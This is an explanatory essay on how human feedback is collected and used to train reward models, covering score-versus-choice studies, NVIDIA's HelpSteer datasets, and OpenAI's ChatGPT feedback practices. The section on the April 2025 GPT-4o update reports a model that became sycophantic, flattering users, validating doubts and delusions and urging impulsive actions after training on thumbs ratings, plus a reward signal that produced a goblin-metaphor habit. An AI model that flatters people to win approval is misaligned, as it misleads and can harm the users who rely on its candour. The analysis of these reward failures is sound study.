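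On these data, at least, a model can faithfully reflect disagreement without losing accuracy. An AUROC of 0.615 is still modest, since the model would rank a divided pair and an agreed one in the wrong order almost four times in ten. For now, it may be more useful for finding cases for people to review than for steering training automatically. Zhang and colleagues used the HelpSteer2 model this way on WildBench, a benchmark made from real user requests, and read the 50 prompts it ranked most divisive. In 21 of them, some models had complied with a request that others refused, and WildBench's judge model had preferred compliance every time.

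## Scores, rankings and written reasons for the same answers

The shop's evaluators could score two replies separately or choose the better one. The reply with the higher score often isn't the one chosen in a direct comparison. Researchers have studied this mismatch by collecting both scores and choices for the same answers, and some have also collected written reasons.

### Scores against choices

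Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) made an early comparison of this kind in *Peering Through Preferences*. They gathered about 5,200 instructions and had Alpaca-7B, a small language model, write five answers to each. In one task, evaluators scored each answer on its own from 1 to 7. In the other, they compared two answers to the same instruction and either picked one or marked them as equal. For both tasks, the researchers asked evaluators to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as well as their own judgement. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo did both tasks on a large scale, and people did them on a smaller sample.

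The researchers then converted each pair of scores into a choice. The answer with the higher score won, and equal scores made a tie. The result differed from the direct choice in 59.4% of 500 comparisons by humans and 58% of 42,000 comparisons by GPT-3.5.

| Scores and direct choice | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in both | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie in the scores, winner in the choice | 27.5% | 29.7% |
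| Winner in the scores, tie in the choice | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the conflict between scores and choices comes from ties. People scored one answer higher but chose the other in only 14.2% of comparisons. When neither the scores nor the choice was a tie, the higher-scored answer was also the chosen one in 66% of comparisons by people and 62% of those by GPT-3.5.

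Scores produced more ties than choices did because evaluators used only part of the scale. About 80% of answers scored above 4, and GPT-3.5 gave most of them a 5 or a 6. Two answers that both get a 6 may not be equally good. Some of GPT-3.5's ties in the choice task are also doubtful. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its pick changed, so some ties reflect only its sensitivity to order.

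The 59.4% looks less alarming beside the disagreement between people doing the same task. Bansal and colleagues compared the majority choice of three evaluators with the choice of a fourth, giving half a point when only one of the two labels was a tie. Agreement was 62.7%. Applying the same rule to the table gives

27.3 + 13.3 + ½ × (27.5 + 17.5) = 63.1%.

People's scores matched the direct choices about as well as one evaluator's choices matched those of three others. Neither figure is high, since unrelated scores and choices with the same mix of labels would agree about 56% of the time. In at least some of the paper's examples, different people did the scoring and the choosing, so ordinary disagreement between evaluators may explain much of the conflict.

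The researchers attribute the conflicts to people attending to different qualities when they score answers than when they choose between them. They found that the conflicting pairs were closer in quality than the others, so a single quality could more easily decide the result. In one example, the evaluators who chose between the answers preferred a dense one and found the other dull, while those who gave scores marked the dense answer down for its density and for not following the task. In another, the reverse happened, and evaluators gave denser answers higher scores but preferred accuracy when choosing. The examples make the explanation plausible, but they don't give developers a rule for correcting one kind of judgement to match the other.

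### Which model appears to win

The form of judgement also affected which trained model looked better. Bansal and colleagues had too few human judgements to train on, so they trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its choices, leaving out the ties. Alpaca then wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the answer it rated highest. Evaluators compared the selected answers with answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

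When people chose between answers, Alpaca won 33.9% of the time on its own, 39.2% with the reward model trained on scores, and 45.1% with the one trained on choices. Those are gains of 5.3 and 11.2 points. When people scored the answers instead, the gains were 5.0 points with the model trained on scores and 4.3 with the one trained on choices. GPT-3.5's evaluations showed a similar pattern.

The researchers conclude that each form of evaluation favours the model trained on the same form, but the evidence is weaker for scores than for choices. The choice-trained model led by 5.9 points when evaluated by choices, while the score-trained model led by only 0.7 points when evaluated by scores. With 553 instructions, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so a safer conclusion is that direct choices revealed a difference between the two models that scores did not.

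### Five scores for each answer

NVIDIA has published a series of datasets called HelpSteer that record people's judgements in several forms. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 evaluators in the United States score two answers to each of 10,681 prompts. The evaluators gave each answer separate scores from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They scored both answers to a prompt one after the other, so that the scores would reflect any large difference in quality.

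At least three people scored each answer. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2, two more people joined, and the researchers kept the three sets of scores that agreed best. They discarded the prompt if the helpfulness scores still differed by more than 2, which removed about 10% of the samples. They also clarified the guidelines and removed evaluators who often disagreed with others. In total, they and their contractor, Scale AI, excluded about half of the annotations.

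They measured agreement with weighted Cohen's κ, which penalises large differences most. It is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. κ rose from 0.465 to 0.791 for helpfulness, and from 0.169 to only 0.428 for coherence.

Some of this rise is automatic, because only the three closest scores are kept. Suppose three evaluators give an answer 1, 4 and 4, and the two extra evaluators give it 1 and 3. All five scores average 2.6, but the three closest (3, 4 and 4) average 3.67, so a divided verdict becomes a favourable one. This is an improvement if the two people who gave a 1 misread the answer, but if only they noticed that the refund period was wrong, the procedure has discarded the most useful judgements.

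The five scores also contain less information than five independent scores would. Helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.943, so one score almost determines the other. Verbosity had a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness, which Wang and colleagues see as an advantage because a reward model that learns to predict verbosity separately is less likely to confuse length with quality.

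Their reward model predicts all five scores for one answer at a time, and training minimises the squared difference between its predictions and the human averages. A version built on Llama 3 70B scored 88.8% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models can pick the better of two answers. The same base model scored 66.1% when they trained it on the original HelpSteer, which had one evaluator per answer. The newer data also contained better answers, so more careful scoring may not explain the whole difference.

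Separate scores remain useful after training because different users may want different things. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses HelpSteer2's scores to define a range of preferences and tests whether models can adapt to each one. A single label marking the better answer would not allow this, because it doesn't record whether that answer was more correct or just shorter.

### How much better?

After scoring both answers, the HelpSteer2 evaluators also chose between them. NVIDIA released these choices later, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes how they were collected and used. Evaluators marked one answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other, which was recorded as 1, 2 or 3, with a minus sign if the first answer was better. They could reject both answers as invalid but could not declare a tie, because the researchers wanted them to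 look closely at small differences.

The guidelines defined each strength. "Slightly better" was for minor differences or matters of taste, when both answers were equally correct and followed the instructions equally well. "Much better" applied if only one answer was correct. So an evaluator at the shop should mark the reply with the 14-day refund period as much better than the one with 7 days, however friendly the second reply is. But "much better" also covered major differences in readability and formatting, so a reader can't tell from a 3 alone whether the losing answer was false or just badly laid out.

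The researchers cleaned the votes much as they had cleaned the scores. They kept the three closest votes on each pair, discarded the pair if these differed by more than 2, then averaged the votes and rounded the result to a whole number. When training reward models, they left out pairs with an average of zero, which made up 22% of the pairs left after this cleaning.

A zero here usually means that evaluators disagreed. Since nobody could vote for a tie, opposing votes that differ by no more than 2 must be −1 and 1. Three such votes always split two to one, as in −1, −1 and 1, which average −0.33 and round to zero. On every pair used for training, therefore, the evaluators whose votes were kept had all picked the same winner. κ rose from 0.489 for the raw votes to 0.878 for this training set, but the researchers had already removed every pair with opposing votes from that set.

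The choices matched the scores far better than in the work of Bansal and colleagues. Strength of preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. Evaluators chose just after scoring both answers, which probably helped keep their judgements consistent, and the researchers had already removed the strongest disagreements. Even so, when two answers had the same helpfulness score, evaluators consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. Direct choices therefore recorded many differences that the five-point scale had missed.

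### Using strength in training

The standard Bradley-Terry loss ignores strength, so a pair marked "slightly better" counts as much as one marked "much better". Wang and colleagues tested two ways to include it. If d is the reward of the preferred answer minus that of the other, and m is the strength from 1 to 3, the losses are:

- standard: −log sigmoid(d)
- margin: −log sigmoid(d − m)
- scaled: −m × log sigmoid(d)

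The margin loss trains the model to leave a larger gap between the rewards when evaluators report a stronger preference. The scaled loss counts a "much better" pair as if it appeared three times in the data.

| Reward gap d and human label | Standard | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "slightly better" | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 1, "much better" | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −3, "much better" | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

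In the middle row, the model scores the preferred answer higher, but by too little, and the margin loss penalises it heavily. The margin loss treats a 3 on the evaluator's form as 3 units of reward, although nothing in the guidelines connects the two scales. The scaled loss makes no such assumption, and its penalties are largest when the model gives the higher score to an answer that people found much worse.

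The researchers trained reward models on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with each form of feedback and tested them on RewardBench.

| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| All five scores | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness scores only | 93.0 |
| Winners only, standard loss | 91.5 |
| Winners and strength, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Winners and strength, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness scores, then winners and strength, scaled loss | 93.7 |
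| Helpfulness scores, then pairs derived from the scores, scaled loss | 92.9 |

Scores and choices did about equally well when the model used the strength of each choice effectively, and combining them did better than either alone. Choices derived from the scores did no better than the scores themselves. This makes sense because the derived choices add no new judgements, while the direct choices include preferences between answers with equal scores.

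The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. When the researchers retrained the best model without 42 prompts that possibly overlapped with RewardBench, its score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. They had also used RewardBench results to choose which version of each model to report. For the model that predicts five scores, they used the benchmark to choose how to weight each score, and the model still did slightly worse than helpfulness alone.

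Their cleaning helped on this test. Putting back the 10% of pairs with widely differing votes lowered the best model's score from 93.7 to 92.7, and using every vote instead of the three closest lowered it further, to 92.3. But RewardBench has one correct choice for each pair, so it can't show whether the cleaning removed views that a fair system should represent.

The difference between direct and derived choices was larger when the researchers used the data to train a chatbot with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 38.1 before training, 40.4 after training on direct choices and 32.6 after training on choices derived from scores. Both kinds of training lowered its Arena-Hard score, from 55.7 to 52.8 with direct choices and to 47.7 with derived ones.

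The training algorithm mattered more than the format of the feedback. The best reward model scored 94.1 on RewardBench after extra tuning. With that model, REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method, raised the Arena-Hard score to 85.0, while PPO reached only 58.6. A poor result after training therefore doesn't prove that the human feedback was poor.

If the shop wants to block every reply below a fixed standard, it needs scores rather than choices. A model trained on helpfulness scores usually gives a number between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. The best model trained on choices gave rewards between −33.5 and 2.65, which are meaningful only for comparing answers to the same prompt.

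### Strength labels from different groups

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger set of choices that NVIDIA released using the same scale. Its 40,476 pairs cover general questions, science, programming and 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 people evaluated the pairs, and those who judged specialist subjects had relevant qualifications. Each evaluator wrote one or two sentences to justify the choice. The researchers cleaned and averaged the votes as before, and again left pairs with an average of zero out of reward-model training.

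On general, scientific and programming tasks, the average scores clustered around −2 and 2, while on multilingual tasks they clustered around zero, as in HelpSteer2. The researchers suggest that Scale AI, which supplied evaluators for all but the multilingual tasks, may have trained them to make stronger judgements. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts were easier, since they came from the same website as the HelpSteer2 prompts.

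Neither explanation is enough on its own. Scale AI also supplied the HelpSteer2 evaluators, whose averages clustered around zero. The programming prompts came from the same website as the multilingual ones, yet the programming averages clustered around −2 and 2. The difference matters if a developer uses the scaled loss, which gives a group that tends to say "better" twice the weight of one that tends to say "slightly better". A developer could check whether the groups use the scale differently by having both judge the same pairs.

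Reward models trained on this data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, about 10 percentage points above the previous best published results. Wang and colleagues had stopped using RewardBench because leading models scored above 95% and some questions contained clues to the answer. In some maths questions, for example, the correct and incorrect answers were formatted differently. These problems are another reason to be cautious about the small RewardBench differences between training methods.

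### Training on the reasons

The evaluators for HelpSteer2-Preference also wrote explanations of their choices, about 480 characters long on average. Most of the reward models above used none of this text. To see whether the explanations would help, the researchers trained another model to read two answers, write a justification like the human ones, and then choose the better one.

The researchers first put the justifications into a common format. Each had to contain a statement such as "Response 1 is better", and they discarded the 7.6% that did not. Some of the discarded justifications described the strengths and weaknesses of each answer without comparing them, and others called the answers equally good. The form did not let evaluators record a tie, so this step removed some of the ties they had reported in writing instead.

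The model that wrote justifications scored 88.1 on RewardBench, and a version trained only to pick the better answer scored 90.0. Both did worse than the models that gave each answer a number. Comparing two answers in one step seems to have been harder than scoring them separately, and learning to write reasons lowered the score further.

The reasons appear to have contained some useful information, since the score was lower, at 86.1, with one explanation per task than with up to three. Their benefit may have been limited because the model had to learn to imitate free-form explanations from about 6,600 tasks, and the evaluators had received little guidance on how to write them. Wang and colleagues warn that a larger or more structured collection might give a different result.

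A language model classified 61.4% of the evaluators' written reasons as discussing correctness or completeness, 23.6% as discussing length and 5.9% as discussing style, such as friendliness. The researchers take the low figure for style as a sign that their guidelines worked. But the guidelines told evaluators to prioritize following instructions and being correct, so an evaluator swayed by a friendly tone might still have given a reason that the guidelines favored.

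### One answer with three reviews

In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked people for written feedback on answers, then had other people use it to edit them. In one example, the prompt was just "Tourism marriage". The model interpreted this as destination weddings and wrote eight numbered points about them, followed by a list of popular places. Three people reviewed the answer, and each review opened with a fixed phrase about how helpful the answer was. These phrases can be converted to HelpSteer2's scale from 0 to 4.

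| Opening phrase | Score | What else the evaluator wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly helpful | 3 | The prompt is unclear, but the model made sensible use of it |
| Mostly helpful | 3 | Some points are generic, and "unique experiences" does not need its own bullet |
| Perfectly helpful | 4 | The explanation is clear and complete |

The average score of 3.33 correctly reflects that the evaluators liked the answer and thought it could be slightly better. Two evaluators gave the same score of 3, but only one of them named something to change.

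In the edit that NVIDIA labels "good", the editor deleted the point about unique experiences, renumbered the others and left almost everything else alone. In the "bad" edit, someone deleted that point too, but also removed the one about the local economy and added advice about prices and marriage laws. The added advice might be useful to a couple planning a wedding, but "bad" here means that the editor went beyond the feedback. A model trained on these labels therefore learns to follow feedback closely, whether or not the feedback is right.

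When the researchers inspected cases where editors had disagreed with the feedback, they found that the reviewers were right much more often than the editors. They suspect that editors avoided large changes because these took more work. On average, the bad edits shortened answers by 122 characters, while the good edits lengthened them by 33.

### Models that write feedback and edit with it

HelpSteer3 contains reviews of 50 to 250 words from more than 7,000 people. For each answer, the researchers again kept the three reviews whose verdicts agreed best. They gave editors only answers that most evaluators had found neither perfect nor useless, because a perfect answer needs no edit and a useless one needs rewriting.

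Editors had to summarise their changes but did not have to say which reviews they had used, so Wang and colleagues used a language model to check whether each summary addressed the faults named in each review. They removed reviews that seemed to have had no effect and those that called the answer perfect, which left an average of 2.3 per edit. This kept the editing model from learning to ignore feedback, but the result depends on how well the language model interpreted a short summary.

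They then trained two models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The feedback model learned to write reviews from 81,642 reviewed answers, and the editing model learned from 14,461 human edits. At first, the editing model copied about 30% of answers unchanged, even when given feedback on clear faults. Copying is easy to learn from edits that leave most of the text alone. The researchers therefore trained a reward model to prefer good edits to both bad edits and unchanged answers. The editing model stopped copying answers after further training with this reward model.

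The feedback model writes ten reviews of each chatbot answer. Software discards the reviews that call the answer perfect and passes up to three of the rest to the editor. With this system, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's score on Arena-Hard rose from 62.4 to 74.8. The score of Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, which NVIDIA had trained with REINFORCE, rose from 85.0 to 87.0.

The researchers replaced parts of the system to find out what caused the second improvement. AlpacaEval 2 has easier questions than Arena-Hard and adjusts for answer length.

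| Version of the system | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| Trained feedback model and trained editor | 62.8 | 87.0 |
| The same, without the editor's extra training | 64.4 | 86.4 |
| Editor trained without feedback | 67.4 | 84.5 |
| Trained feedback model, chatbot edits its own answer | 66.2 | 85.4 |
| Chatbot reviews and edits its own answer | 64.6 | 84.6 |

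The fairest test of feedback is to compare the two editors without the extra training. The one that received feedback scored 1.9 points higher on Arena-Hard and 3 points lower on AlpacaEval 2. Wang and colleagues conclude that feedback helps with hard questions, where the editor needs to know what is wrong, but not with easy ones. This is plausible, but each Arena-Hard score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the 1.9-point difference is weak evidence.

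Many of the generated reviews were too vague to help. Like the first review of the wedding answer, they described an answer's quality without naming anything to improve. The researchers estimate that about two in ten reviews typically had usable criticism. They generated more and ranked them by how many words such as "however", "lack" and "but" they contained, a crude sign of criticism. Increasing the usable reviews from 2 to 16 per answer raised the Arena-Hard score from 87.0 to 89.0.

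They then combined this with several first drafts per question and scored 91.0, or 92.7 with a better model for selecting the final answer. That system generated about 16 times as much text as answering once. Picking the best of 16 ordinary answers used similar compute and scored 88.5, so feedback and editing raised the score beyond what extra attempts alone achieved.

All these scores come from judge models, so the researchers ran a small test with people. Eight of their colleagues compared the full system's answers with the original answers to 50 questions, with three people judging each question. The researchers excluded six questions where someone found both answers invalid. On the other 44, the colleagues rated the full system's answer better on 16, worse on 7 and about the same on 21. If the system made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur about 9% of the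 time.

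## ChatGPT in 2025 and 2026: thumbs, testers' remarks and paid reviewers

ChatGPT users who press the thumb buttons judge answers to their own questions, without the written guidelines that NVIDIA's raters followed. In April 2025, OpenAI added these ratings to the reward used to train an update of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, or too eager to please.

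OpenAI first explained the problem in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* followed on 2 May, with details of the training, the tests and the decision to launch. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

### Thumbs as one reward among several

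InstructGPT learned from a single reward model. By 2025, OpenAI was combining several reward signals, which covered whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked it, and whether it followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The result of training depends on how much weight each signal gets.

In the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with memory updates and fresher data, among other changes. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

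A signal can lose influence without changing at all. Suppose a user plans to put his savings into a friend's café and asks ChatGPT what it thinks. A candid reply lists the risks, and a flattering one calls the plan brave. The primary signal favours the candid reply by 1, the thumbs favour the flattering one by 2, and training adds the thumbs with a weight of w. The candid reply's overall lead is then 1 − 2w. If the model starts out equally likely to give either reply and β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.5, training to the exact optimum would have these results:

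| Weight of the thumbs | Candid reply's lead | How often the model gives the candid reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 88% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | 27% |

The primary signal favours candour equally in every row. Neither of OpenAI's posts gives the real weights or explains what its primary signal measured.

A thumb also applies to only one reply at one moment. The user with the café plan can press the button seconds after reading, long before he knows whether the café will survive. If ChatGPT agrees with him too readily for several weeks, each reply may still look fine on its own. In its first post, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

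OpenAI still considers thumbs useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since people may give it to an answer because it is correct or because it is pleasant. Training on thumbs-down alone wouldn't solve the problem, because users who hoped for encouragement might give a thumbs-down to a candid reply.

### Did the thumbs cause it?

OpenAI established that it had added thumbs to the reward and that the updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, but it only suggested that the thumbs caused the sycophancy. User feedback, it wrote, "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", which "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI also said that several changes had combined to cause the problem, but called this an early assessment. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

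Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI had no launch evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy, so the thumbs signal may still have contributed to it. OpenAI could have measured the signal's effect by training the model with and without it and counting the sycophantic answers from each version. Because OpenAI suspects that a combination of changes caused the problem, it would also have to vary the other changes. Testing every combination of the three it named would take 2³ = 8 training runs.

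Neither post reports a comparison of this kind. The thumbs ratings are a plausible cause, because a model can be agreeable on almost any prompt, just as it can be wordy. But OpenAI has not shown that the update would have been acceptable without them.

### Good numbers and an uneasy feeling

OpenAI had run offline evaluations of the update, using sets of test prompts to measure its personality, general usefulness and skills such as maths and coding. Its safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users, but also covered questions about topics such as suicide and health. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and their patterns of use.

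The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the A/B test seemed to show that people liked the model. The New York Times later investigated the launch and interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. Four employees told the newspaper that users preferred the version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily, according to Khaleej Times' reprint of the investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

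OpenAI's posts contain no figures from the A/B test, but such tests can be very precise. If two versions each receive 100,000 independent ratings and about 90% are thumbs up, the standard error of the difference is 0.13 percentage points. A rise of half a point would be almost four standard errors, so OpenAI could be confident that users approved more often. It still wouldn't know why, because a model could get the same result by solving more problems or by flattering users more.

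The A/B test was also a weak check on the new reward because it counted thumbs up as one sign of success, and OpenAI had trained the model to get them. Side-by-side choices and return visits are separate measurements, but they also mainly reflect what users like.

The expert testers were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec well, so they could judge the model by another standard. They spent a lot of time with each new model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. According to OpenAI, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

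OpenAI had a model with good test results, but testers had raised what it called "subjective flags", and it had to decide whether to hold the model back because of them. It launched the model because users had responded well. In its second post, OpenAI admitted that this was the wrong decision and that the testers had noticed something its measurements had not captured.

"Slightly off", like "not great" in the shop's case, gave engineers nothing specific to change. Suppose a tester had written, "It called the café plan brave and left out the risks that the current version mentions." Engineers could then have given 300 similar plans to both versions and counted how often each mentioned the risks. If the current version did so 80% of the time and the new one 60%, the gap would be more than five standard errors, which would be as convincing as the A/B result and would measure the fault.

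The New York Times investigation raises some doubt about how vague the warning was. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, confirmed that the team thought HH felt off. But the article also describes specific faults. HH was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told the newspaper that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, and the article implies that this happened before the launch. If so, staff had named the fault even though the formal testing did not flag it.

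The decision-makers may have received a vaguer version of the warning, or they may have understood it and preferred the A/B results. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* supports the second explanation, reporting that management approved the release to prioritise engagement despite the team's concerns. If managers understood the warning and overruled it, more specific notes would not have helped much.

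### Withdrawal and promised changes

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. OpenAI doesn't say whether this feedback was thumbs ratings or written complaints, which would be useful to know because users' thumbs ratings had helped to justify the launch.

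Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before a conversation, to limit the harm quickly. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. That version, from March, also had sycophancy problems, as The Decoder points out, so the rollback removed only what the update had added.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (made-up facts) as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

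Letting a tester's unease block a release can hold back good updates, because people sometimes dislike a change only because it is unfamiliar. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so testers would have had many changes to get used to. Its posts don't explain how staff should tell a serious warning from a matter of taste.

In the first post, OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when collecting and using feedback. This addresses a weakness of thumbs ratings, which people give within seconds, but long-term satisfaction is harder to turn into a reward. If someone is still happy with ChatGPT after three months and hundreds of replies, OpenAI can't easily tell which replies were responsible.

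The same post promised users a choice of default personalities. OpenAI later offered one called "Nerdy", which led to another problem with a reward signal. A year after the sycophancy episode, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reported that a signal meant to flag good answers had accidentally favoured metaphors about goblins, gremlins and similar creatures.

Mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, which works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as in other responses. A feedback loop in training then spread the overuse of the word to other modes.

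OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026. It removed the reward signal that had favoured goblins and filtered training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had already started training before the company found the cause, and employees noticed its affinity for goblins as soon as they began testing it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

OpenAI was able to trace this habit to one reward signal, but in its posts on GPT-4o it did not do the same for sycophancy. Mentions of goblins are easier to investigate than flattery because software can count the word, while counting flattery requires someone to judge whether each compliment was deserved.

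### What Project Lily asks of reviewers

OpenAI also pays people to judge ChatGPT's manner directly. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media on 14 September, uses leaked documents to describe this work. Hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and critique possible responses. Their instructions include making ChatGPT less sycophantic and discouraging it from presenting itself as human.

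The French technology site Clubic describes the form. A reviewer first reads the conversation and summarises in one sentence what the user wants. She then compares four responses and notes at least three things that match or depart from the behaviour OpenAI wants. She scores each response from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve) and justifies her judgement in writing.

A reviewer's four seven-point scores can carry up to 11.2 bits, compared with at most 1 for a thumb, and the written parts can also identify a fault. A user who sees only the flattering reply about the café might give it a thumbs-up. A reviewer who also sees the candid reply could score the flattering one 2 and write that it praises the plan without mentioning any risks.

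The one-sentence summary helps explain disagreements. If one reviewer thinks the user wants advice and another thinks he wants encouragement, they will probably score the flattering reply differently, and their summaries will show why.

A reviewer has no savings at stake and is less likely than the user to be swayed by praise, but has to infer what the user wanted. OpenAI sometimes gives the reviewer a summary of the user's stored memories, which can include where he lives and how he has used ChatGPT before.

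The company also runs conversations through Privacy Filter, a model meant to remove personal information. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter can remove too much or too little. If it deleted "Lyon" from the conversation about the coat, a reviewer could miss that the refund period was wrong.

The form would not necessarily catch that error anyway. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* says that Project Lily doesn't grade factual accuracy beyond obvious mistakes. However, Cox quotes an instruction guide that calls for accurate help in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", and Clubic adds that reviewers should take extra care with medical, legal or financial answers that lack sources. A polite reply with the wrong refund period might still get a 7, and a developer who treated that number as a measure of overall quality would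 be misreading it.

The reviewers' standards also change. International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily* lists fewer emojis, less "AI-speak" and more restrained, professional language among OpenAI's aims. One reviewer told 404 Media that the guidelines change often and have sometimes contradicted one another. If OpenAI changed its advice on warmth in June, a reviewer could correctly give the same reply a 6 in May and a 4 in July. Anyone analysing the scores later might mistake the difference for random inconsistency unless OpenAI had recorded which version of the guidelines applied to each review.

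The documents do not show how OpenAI uses the scores and critiques in training. It could train a reward model directly on the scores or convert them into preference pairs. Staff might read the critiques, or software might discard them. If training used only the scores, the reviewer's remark about the missing risks would not reach the model.

The Insider's Russian news report *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT* notes that the documents also don't identify which model OpenAI is training this way, so outsiders can't check whether Project Lily has made ChatGPT less sycophantic.

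### Reviewers who use AI or choose at random

A week after his first report, Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, described reviews that may contain no human judgement. He spoke to three contractors who worked on OpenAI projects, some of which can involve more than 10,000 people. Two said that contractors had lost their work for using AI. One contractor admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

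Two of the three worked for Mercor, a company that hires people to review ChatGPT material. Mercor told Cox that its contracts ban using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. One contractor claimed that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught, but neither the company nor the documents gave a count.

A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, admitted to Cox that they had chosen responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Cox doesn't connect these choices to Project Lily.

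Deliberate sabotage does more damage than carelessness. Suppose honest reviewers choose the better of two responses 90% of the time. If 10% of reviewers choose at random instead, the share of correct choices falls to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86%. If the same 10% try to pick the worse response and succeed 90% of the time, the share falls to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, which is twice the loss. Reviewers as a group still choose the better response most of the time.

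In the longer quotation in International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, the contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating results too. That defence is reasonable if several people judge each response, but weaker if only one does.

Reviews written with AI pose a different problem, because their errors may not be random. If many contractors paste responses into the same chatbot, they may all get the same wrong verdict. Statistical screening that treats agreement between reviewers as a sign of accuracy could then rate these contractors as especially reliable. If the chatbot also favours agreeable answers, its bias enters the feedback that OpenAI wanted from people. Cox mentions model collapse, in which models get worse after training on AI-generated text, but International Business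 Times Australia notes that his report does not prove this has happened at OpenAI.

A long form gives reviewers more reason to take shortcuts. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert who did similar work for a leading AI lab. The client sharply reduced the time allowed for each task, and she and her colleagues weren't paid for assignments that ran over. The report doesn't link her to Project Lily, but Lily's reviewers would also be tempted to take shortcuts if they had too little time to read four responses and justify their scores.

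The contractors who check other people's reviews look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and unusually fast work. Their instructions ban automatic AI detectors as unreliable and tell them to judge the overall pattern rather than one clue. Most of these signs are in the writing, so a reviewer who copied a chatbot's scores but took time to write an ordinary justification might go unnoticed.

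The instructions also forbid checkers from telling evaluators why they suspect AI use, since this would help cheaters hide it. An honest evaluator with a repetitive style would therefore not learn what had looked suspicious or how to avoid it next time.

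## Corrections typed by users: how much detail a model needs

A user who gets a bad answer often just types a reply. The customer in Lyon might write, "No, it's 14 days in France." Such a comment costs the developer nothing to collect, and it can show what was wrong, which a thumbs-down can't. Researchers disagree about how much such comments can help a model. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that they were a noisy signal that improved a model on short test questions but made it worse on long ones. In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend replied in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the comments work well and that the usual way of evaluating answers hides this.

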